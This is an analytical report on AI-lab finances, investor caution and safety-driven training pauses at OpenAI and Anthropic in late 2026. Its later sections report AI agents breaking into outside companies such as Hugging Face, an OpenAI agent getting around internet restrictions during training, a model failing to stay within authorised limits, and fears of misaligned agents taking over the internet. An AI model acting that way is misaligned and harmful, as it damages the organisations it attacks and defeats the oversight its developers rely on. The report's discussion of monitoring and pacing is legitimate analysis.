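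Oracle made larger concessions, and it has the weakest finances of the five. The rating agency S&P Global had downgraded its credit in July, and Oracle had since sold $20 billion of new shares. In October it promised to raise no more than another $20 billion for AI up to its 2030 financial year. It has also been asking customers to pay for chips in advance or bring their own. Oracle (2026) said in June that such arrangements already covered $75 billion of hardware. Oracle can therefore keep growing its cloud business while others provide more of the money, but that growth still depends on their funding.

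Fund managers doubt that the others can carry on like this. PYMNTS Intelligence cites Bank of America's November survey, in which 52% expected at least one hyperscaler (a company that runs very large cloud data centres) to announce a spending cut within six months. Only 16% wanted companies to increase capital expenditure, the smallest share since May 2020. The managers had also just made their biggest monthly cut in technology holdings since 2006. They had therefore moved money as well as expressed doubt, although selling shares to other investors doesn't take cash from companies such as Alphabet.

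The companies' customers sounded more confident. PYMNTS Intelligence also surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies; 73% expected to raise their AI budgets over the next year, and none planned a cut. But they answered between May and July, before share prices fell in the autumn, and a company can easily change its budget if sales are lower than expected.

If one hyperscaler cut its spending, others could follow, as in the two-lab contest described earlier. Amazon might have less reason to hurry if Alphabet slowed down, or it might keep building to win the customers Alphabet could no longer serve.

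## Investors grow cautious about OpenAI and Anthropic, October to December 2026

Between October and December 2026, investors and lenders became warier of OpenAI and of many smaller companies that rent computing power to AI labs. Unlike large technology companies, these companies could not pay for most of their data centres out of their own earnings. Anthropic, however, raised more than $100 billion in the same weeks that OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion.

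### How far shares fell

The Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, peaked on 6 October. AI shares dropped around two days later, after a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was much lower than investors had believed. By 2 November the index was more than 10% below its peak, which traders call a correction. According to Bloomberg's *Nasdaq 100 Enters Correction as Megacap Results Amplify AI Fears* (2026), this was its third correction of the year, and the index was still up 11% for 2026. By comparison, the broader Nasdaq index fell by a third in 2022.

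Investors mostly worried that companies were spending too much on AI and might wait years for a return. The election on 3 November also raised the prospect of stricter rules for data centres. Shares fell again around 20 November, when the chipmaker AMD lost almost 10% after the short-seller Hunterbrook accused it of financing its own customers. AMD disputed the reports, and short-sellers profit when a share price falls.

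These worries had little to do with AGI. One quarter of Alphabet's search revenue helped set off the fall, but it would hardly matter to someone who expected the first AGI to decide everything within a few years. Most shareholders probably never held the winner-take-all belief strongly, if at all.

### Loans become more expensive

The riskiest borrowers, such as CoreWeave, suffered most. CoreWeave rents AI chips to other companies and relies heavily on debt. Investors sold so many of its bonds in October that some yielded about 15%, according to SGGP's *Ngân hàng dè dặt với các khoản vay*, a Vietnamese summary of the financial press. Its competitor Nebius abandoned a plan to sell high-yield bonds and took a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup instead.

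Stronger companies paid only a little more. The extra interest the largest cloud companies pay on ten-year debt had grown by about half a percentage point during the year, according to *Bankat dhe investitorët bëhen të kujdesshëm ndaj borxhit të inteligjencës artificiale* (2026), an Albanian article that relays Reuters. For strong industrial companies, it had grown by 0.2 points. Some bankers told Reuters that they would now hesitate to finance an AI project even if one of the biggest technology companies guaranteed the loan.

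Some banks wanted to reduce their existing lending to data centres. ING and Société Générale tried to sell $800 million of these loans, according to Omni's *Oro för AI-utbyggnaden*, citing the Financial Times. But banks had been selling such loans for months, so the fall in shares can't have been the original reason. Newcomer, a newsletter about start-ups, cites a Wall Street Journal report that investment firms had promised about $500 billion of data centre loans in August and had paid out nothing by mid-November. Lenders often release construction loans in stages, so this may not be a sign of trouble.

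Chip companies also finance the industry. Nvidia and its venture arm had made a record 121 investments in 2026 by late November. Colette Kress planned to slow the pace of investment while she was standing in for Jensen Huang, but he soon returned and may disagree.

Lenders that autumn had mostly raised their prices instead of rationing credit, which in the earlier two-lab example slows labs only somewhat.

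### OpenAI's unfinished round

In September OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Demand was weaker than it had expected, so it lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and gave investors more time, according to the Financial Times, as cited in Exame (2026). Investors reportedly wired the first $11 billion on 6 November (Deutscher, 2026), but OpenAI had not completed the round on 1 December. It also postponed its share listing from 2026 to the first half of 2027.

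OpenAI had closed a $122 billion round in March, and its rounds since ChatGPT had usually exceeded their targets. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (2026) reports that advisers were now describing an unprecedented lack of interest among wealthy private clients. One investor said the air had gone out of the bubble.

However, $1.25 trillion is 47% more than OpenAI's valuation in March, so investors were rejecting the price more than the company. An investment of $30 billion would buy about 2.4% of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, compared with about 3.5% at March's valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI might therefore have raised the full amount by selling roughly one more percentage point of the company.

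A founder who thinks second place is worthless should accept that trade readily. OpenAI's apparent reluctance suggests that it didn't feel desperate, or that it cared about more than winning. A lower valuation would also have reduced the value of employees' shares and perhaps hurt the later listing. Nobody outside the talks knows whether enough investors would have bought shares at that price.

### Anthropic's listing

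On 26 October, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document required before a public share sale. Reports at the time valued the company at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that by 11 November Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. It listed the following week at about $1.5 trillion, and its shares rose while the wider market fell. By 1 December, its value had slipped to about $1.4 trillion.

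Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its public offering and another $26 billion privately, according to ynet's *האוויר יצא מהבועה* (2026). One investor called OpenAI the biggest loser from the listing, because the two companies seek money from many of the same people.

Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani* (2026) lists the private buyers as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. These companies, which make chips or sell computing, supplied about a quarter of the new money, and some of it will return to them as Anthropic pays its bills. This kind of circular financing worried investors in AMD.

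OpenAI and Anthropic together received about $118 billion in November, almost as much as OpenAI's record round in March. So outside money wasn't scarce for frontier labs as a group, but investors had started to prefer the one that was close to making a profit.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026), a Reuters report based on a confidential draft of the prospectus, breaks down the company's commitments to six partners:

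| Partner | Amount | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | Mostly not |
| Google | $111.1 billion | No, it must pay even if it doesn't use the capacity |
| Amazon | $110 billion | No, on similar terms |
| xAI, owned by SpaceX | Up to $84.5 billion | Mostly, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |
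| AMD | Over $20 billion | Not reported |

The commitments that Anthropic can't easily cancel come to about 80% of the total. By 12 November the known total had reached $900.9 billion, with about half due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). The two totals probably count different things, so the difference doesn't measure how much more Anthropic committed to spend that autumn. Anthropic did expand its agreements with SpaceX, which could reach $120.5 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026).

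Anthropic gives a business reason for signing so much, saying it expects demand for advanced AI to exceed supply and to be "limited principally by the availability of compute." It also warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply its computing while building rival models, so their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. Anthropic also needs money from competitors to pay for this computing.

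In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the blogger thezvi writes that Anthropic's central plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. It also won't slow development on its own.

This sounds much like the 2023 pitch, in which Anthropic told investors that the leading labs would soon be too far ahead to catch. A prospectus is somewhat better evidence than a pitch, because investors can sue over false statements. But the threat of lawsuits also encourages companies to list every risk they can think of, and Anthropic lists 88. Anthropic loses nothing by warning that rivals might win, and losing customers to a rival is much milder than being dominated by one.

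Another disclosure makes a lasting lead look less likely. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including labs that used Claude's answers for distillation. That would be roughly $2 billion of the $33 billion it earned in nine months. If rivals are paying that much to copy Claude, they presumably find it worthwhile.

Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. New shareholders can stop buying shares but can't replace the founders. If investors lost interest in AGI, the founders would still decide, based on their own beliefs, what Anthropic did with its remaining money.

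### The $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter. Comparing the two figures overstates the improvement in its finances, because a net loss includes changes in the value of a company's financial obligations, while an operating loss covers the cost of running the business.

Of the $80.7 billion, $72.4 billion came from convertible notes and similar instruments, on which Anthropic recorded a loss because its own value had risen sharply. Convertible notes are loans that investors can exchange for shares. If investors lend a company $1 billion that they can exchange for $1 billion of shares, and the share price then triples, the company owes them something worth $3 billion. It has to record a $2 billion loss, even though it hasn't paid out any money.

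Anthropic's operating loss for the same six months was $693 million, and it made an operating profit of almost $1 billion in the second quarter. Its operations generated a net $6.6 billion in cash over the first nine months of 2026.

OpenAI's losses are much closer to real spending. Its operating loss in the third quarter was about $13.5 billion, or $10.9 billion on the adjusted basis in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The lower figure probably leaves out the shares OpenAI gives to staff. OpenAI's revenue that quarter was $10 billion, compared with Anthropic's $17 billion. The revenue gap is somewhat exaggerated because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, as *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains. This accounting difference shouldn't affect the gap in losses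 much, since a company that counts the whole sale also has to count the partner's cut as a cost.

### How long OpenAI's money would last

OpenAI held over $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March, up from about $40 billion three months earlier, according to Columbus Post's *OpenAI Burned $3.7 Billion in First Quarter of 2026 Despite Surging Revenue* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) gives its expected cash burn as $45 billion for the whole year and $40 billion for 2027. Since it burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, it would burn another $41.3 billion by the end of December. Adding the $11 billion that arrived in November leaves:

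73 − 41.3 + 11 = about $43 billion

The table shows how long this would last from the start of 2027 with no other new money:

| Assumption about 2027 | Monthly cash burn | $43 billion lasts | With the round's last $9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI meets its forecast | $3.3 billion | 13 months | 16 months |
| Burn continues at its average for April–December 2026 | $4.6 billion | 9 months | 11 months |
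| Revenue only doubles to $70 billion, and costs don't fall | $6.3 billion | 7 months | 8 months |

OpenAI's forecast relies on revenue tripling to $105 billion. The second row may be too optimistic because spending surged in the second half of 2026, and the third may be too pessimistic because a company with fewer customers needs less computing to serve them.

All three rows could badly underestimate OpenAI's reserves. Its cash rose by only $33 billion in the first quarter, so it can have received no more than about $37 billion of March's $122 billion by then. If investors have since paid the other $85 billion, OpenAI could continue for another year and a half at the recent rate. It isn't clear how much they have paid or what conditions they attached.

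OpenAI could also borrow, but it has no credit rating from the major agencies. If it had to pay the 15% that some of CoreWeave's bonds yielded, a $20 billion loan would cost $3 billion a year in interest.

How much OpenAI could save by cutting back depends on its contracts. 张 (2026), in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*, describes about $665 billion of computing purchases through 2030 as irrevocable. But in February The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026) gave the same sum as OpenAI's expected spending on training and running models, which would mean at least some of it is planned rather than contractually owed. Critics of the funding round have complained that OpenAI's spending commitments aren't binding. If they are right, OpenAI could abandon some of those commitments, which might reassure an investor who fears bankruptcy.

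### How long Anthropic's money would last

Anthropic could keep spending at its current rate indefinitely, because its operations bring in more cash than they use. In the first half of 2026, it earned $16.3 billion from customers and spent $2.4 billion on serving them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). It also spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use. Unlike in 2025, its revenue from customers was enough to cover that too.

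Its current rate won't last, though. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest computing contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity. The computing Anthropic buys now cost about $22 billion a year at the second quarter's rate. If the new contracts replace it, and revenue and other costs stay at their third-quarter levels, Anthropic would lose about $83 billion a year. By thezvi's reading, it had $131 billion on hand before the listing, so it now has around $238 billion, enough to cover those losses for a little under three years.

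This is a deliberately harsh case. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter, the suppliers will deliver over several years, and Anthropic can cancel most of what it ordered from SpaceX. Still, a lab with healthy operations and over $200 billion could run out of money before 2031 if its sales stopped growing.

### What the labs did differently

Neither lab appears to have cut training, hiring or computing that autumn because of money. OpenAI did discuss lowering its expectations for computing capacity in 2027, but Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) attributes this to the success of candidates who want to restrict data centres. *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake* (Combs, 2026) reported the same day that OpenAI was promising to change how it builds data centres. Both labs had delayed some training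 in the summer, but for safety reasons.

OpenAI's forecasts suggest that it was planning to spend more. Revenue plus cash burn gives a rough estimate of total cash spending:

| Year | Spending implied in February | Spending implied in December |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 + 25 = $55 billion | 35 + 45 = $80 billion |
| 2027 | 62 + 57 = $119 billion | 105 + 40 = $145 billion |

OpenAI expected to burn less cash in 2027 than it had forecast in February, but only because it expected much more revenue, since its planned spending had risen by $26 billion. OpenAI may have prepared the later forecast before it realized how difficult the funding round would be.

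The clearest cuts for financial reasons came earlier. By March OpenAI had reduced its computing plans for the rest of the decade from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion. *OpenAI’s Obsession With Data Centers Is Running Into Trouble* (Tangermann, 2026) links this to investor pressure ahead of a listing. In April OpenAI gave up a direct contract for computing in Norway because renting the same capacity through Microsoft was cheaper, and it paused a British project, apparently over energy costs and regulation, according to *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* (Techzine, 2026).

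OpenAI made these cuts around the time of its record $122 billion round, so labs evidently economize even when investors are generous. It also began closing secondary projects such as its video app Sora while concentrating on its coding tool, according to Коммерсантъ's *WSJ* (2026). Cutting side projects to focus on the main contest may be a sign of racing. But Anthropic was taking OpenAI's coding customers, so a company that cared only about revenue would have made the same choice.

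Construction continued while share prices fell. On 20 November Oracle said that its contract to build data centres for OpenAI was fully funded, after a final round of about $10 billion in shares and $10 billion in debt. It said that its Abilene campus in Texas, where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, was nearly complete, and that it would hand over Nvidia's newest chips at the next site within weeks (statement reported by CNA). Oracle was trying to reassure its shareholders, but it probably didn't invent a funding round that they could check.

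The labs also kept releasing new models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, and in the week of Anthropic's listing Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which ranked at or near the top on standard tests.

### Why two months is too short

Labs order computing power long before they use it. Anthropic links its mid-2026 revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. A lab that stopped ordering chips in November 2026 might therefore look unchanged to outsiders until November 2027 or later.

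OpenAI also hadn't run out of money. By the estimates above, it would have to choose between frontier training and its other costs sometime between the summer of 2027 and early 2028, or later if investors pay the rest of what they promised in March. It hopes to list its shares before then, and the listing could postpone the choice further.

Even if money runs short, contracts will make the labs' behaviour harder to interpret. Anthropic has to pay Google and Amazon whether or not it uses their computers, so it would have good reason to keep training models on them even if its founders stopped believing in a winner-take-all race. Whether it keeps its agreements with SpaceX would be more informative, because it can leave most of them with 90 days' notice.

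## Developers slow down for safety reasons, July to December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work in the second half of 2026 and gave safety as the reason. A lab that runs out of money has to slow down whatever its founders believe, but anyone who thinks the first AGI will decide everything should be very reluctant to slow down while they have plenty of money.

### The employees' letter and the summer pauses

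In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development deliberately, according to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter. By 28 July, 533 of the signatories worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement within hours.

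The endorsement required little sacrifice from the companies. Critics complained that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the companies could stop on their own. Signing may have felt riskier to employees, since 267 of them withheld their names.

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nine days later Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations, according to a list of incidents in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Both labs then paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success:

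- **OpenAI** paused the training that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, by its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026).
- **Anthropic** paused some of its training environments while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened the sealed-off systems in which its agents work. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It still released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September.

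The break-ins seem more likely than the letter to have caused these pauses, because a lab that can't keep its agents inside a test has an urgent practical problem. Fortune quotes a commentator known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who hoped the labs would act "proactively" next time. Some people in the industry thought the letter had caused the pauses.

### OpenAI stops again in September

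On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around the company's internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with tools such as a web browser. It said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

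About a week later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and Reuters reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

This pause was much broader than the one in August, but OpenAI kept selling its existing models and released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. Its long-term aim didn't change. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which OpenAI published the day after the chatbot incident, still lists building an automated AI researcher as the first goal.

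Musk said that month that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A lab that withholds a model loses revenue, but it doesn't necessarily lose its place in a race to AGI, because researchers can keep using the model to build the next one. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore weaker evidence against a winner-take-all belief than the pause in training is.

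### Two proposals and a six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argued that labs should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He wrote that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that such a group could take over the entire internet within 6–12 months. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger, but he now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce that danger.

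Amodei proposed that labs give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that companies in democracies coordinate on standards and speed, and that governments seek an agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic committed only to the first step. He also said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

On 22 November Pachocki called on developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on how much their monitoring of models must improve before anyone crosses each threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI built on this idea eight days later by suggesting perplexity as one of the measures. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as unsure about the next piece of a text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss in OpenAI's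 scaling laws.

Pachocki acknowledges that labs' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't measure the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting. So a lab could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much more capable. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published. The proposal didn't by itself stop any work.

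Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by then. Anthropic had also held back the full internal use of one frontier model and would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, a Reuters report. Safety work is exempt from the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a blog post that isn't a strong source.

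Anthropic used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, but only after releasing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier that month (Actualno, *Страх от загуба на контрол*, 2026).

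### Money and pace

Lack of money can't explain these decisions. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after a record share listing, and had raised about $107 billion that month. OpenAI's pauses began in August and September, before the October report on its revenue and its struggle to fill a funding round. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have made investors a little warier, but their reported complaints were about revenue and price.

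Anthropic's wealth probably made the delay easier, as it had when the company held back Claude in 2022. If capital were scarce, developers could therefore skip some voluntary pauses. At the second quarter's rate, all Anthropic's computing cost about $22 billion a year, or about $2.5 billion for six weeks, just over 2% of what the company had raised in November. That figure overstates the waste, because Anthropic could use the same computers to serve customers or do safety research. The loss of revenue and position is harder to estimate. Amodei called the setbacks "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

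The delay also has to be judged against Anthropic's pace. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. A lab that doubled its speed and then made no progress for six weeks would still achieve in half a year what used to take 40 weeks.

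According to one close reading of its October prospectus, Anthropic had said it wouldn't slow development on its own. A month later it did, with a six-week delay. Either its leaders had changed their minds or they didn't count the delay as slowing down.

### Other reasons to stop

Security failures explain the summer pauses and OpenAI's September pause well. A lab that expected the winner to take everything would also stop to repair agents that ignored their limits, since an AGI it couldn't control would be useless to it. The pauses are therefore weak evidence about whether anyone holds that winner-take-all belief.

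Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had led to the November delay. Nolan reports rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, but the company hasn't confirmed them and some experts doubt them. Part of the delay also helps Anthropic compete, since one purpose was to make its next model harder to steal.

Legal risk may have contributed to the slowdown. A developer could be liable for the damage if its agent broke into another company, and would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care if it kept training that agent. A lawsuit also seeks to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing AI. But Google kept releasing frontier models despite facing the same risks, and it admitted in September that Gemini had broken into three companies.

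Regulation might explain the timing. Democrats take control of Congress in January, just as Anthropic's delay is due to end, and Amodei's proposals for legislation will be more persuasive if his own company has already accepted some restraint. His interest in regulation predates the election. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models.

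Reputation seems the most plausible of the less flattering explanations for the November delay. Nolan describes safety researchers breaking with Anthropic, a coalition declaring days before the listing that Anthropic was not a safe lab, and more than 100 people protesting outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. Amodei says many recruits joined the company because of some responsible practice. Since 533 employees were on record in favour of pacing, Anthropic might have lost people it needed if it had refused to slow down. In that case, a short delay could even improve its chances of winning.

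Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. Reuters attributed the short 14-day wait partly to investor pressure to release models. That is hard to reconcile with the rise, although a share price can move for many reasons in one day.

### Rivals who kept going

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth Gemini 4 model since mid-October according to Freedom Bunker. Google said the model ranked first on an index of coding agents. The release shows how little the September appeals affected Google's schedule, though it can't have been a response to Anthropic's delay, which became public 12 days later. Hassabis had supported Amodei's first essay, according to the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, but someone can support a slowdown for everyone and still refuse to slow down first.

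Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic. In September he implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. He argued that each company can decide when to wait. This works if a company bears the full consequences of its own mistakes, which the labs in Gan's model do not.

Critics have suspected Amodei of wanting to lock in Anthropic's lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing its share listing when Amodei published the September essay. A speed limit for all developers would tend to preserve their current ranking. The objection applies less to the November delay, which allowed rivals to catch up.

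### Why Amodei asks for a law

If one lab slows down alone, customers and researchers can move to a faster one. The labs could agree to slow down together, but that may break antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors to limit supply. Lawfare argues that even uncertainty about the law discourages cooperation on safety. It quotes a leading lab, which said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

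A law would apply to every American lab, including those that didn't want to join. Amodei also writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But Congress is slow, so he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

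*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the general pace of development. Under the speed limit, labs would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. If a lab produced such a model every four months and could do no capability research during the wait, Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by about 11%, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by half to three-quarters. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model.

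The White House accord of 29 September is much less demanding. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, nobody can enforce it in court, and it sets no limit on the speed of development. It may help most with verification, because a lab that would slow down only if its rivals did needs a way to check on them, and the accord at least commits Google, Meta and xAI to outside auditors.

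Even willing labs have found this difficult. Thezvi writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full access the labs promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

### How much six weeks is worth

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A strict winner-take-all belief seems to rule out giving up that much time, though this depends on how accurately a lab can predict the finish of the race.

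Suppose two labs each have a 50% chance of building AGI first, and the first to build it takes everything. One lab then waits six weeks. If both labs' finishing dates are very uncertain, the delay will seldom decide who wins. The table assumes that errors in the estimated finishing dates are independent and normally distributed. The last column also assumes that the lab that waits values only winning with a safe AGI, and that its AGI would have had a 60% chance of being safe without the delay.

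| Typical error in predicting each lab's finishing date | Chance of winning after a six-week delay | Chance of safety needed to make the delay worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 16% | Over 100%, so never worthwhile |
| 3 months | 37% | 81% |
| 12 months | 47% | 64% |

In June Amodei thought powerful AI was likely if the scaling trends continued for only another year or two, and nobody can predict its arrival to within a month, so the last row is probably closest to his situation. In that situation, a founder who fully believed that the winner takes everything could accept a six-week delay in return for a modest gain in safety. The delay matters even less in Gan's milder contest, where falling six weeks behind two level rivals reduces a lab's chance of the prize from 33% to about 31%.

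So the delay is strong evidence only against an extreme form of the winner-take-all belief, in which the labs are nearly tied and about to reach AGI. Extending the delay in January, after more releases from Google, would be a bigger sacrifice for Anthropic and reveal more about its priorities.

Amodei still thinks it matters a great deal who wins. He opposes a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He estimates that American labs are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of China, so a six-week delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of such a lead. The same delay could use up half of a three-month lead over Google or OpenAI. He seems much more willing to risk losing to another American lab than to China.
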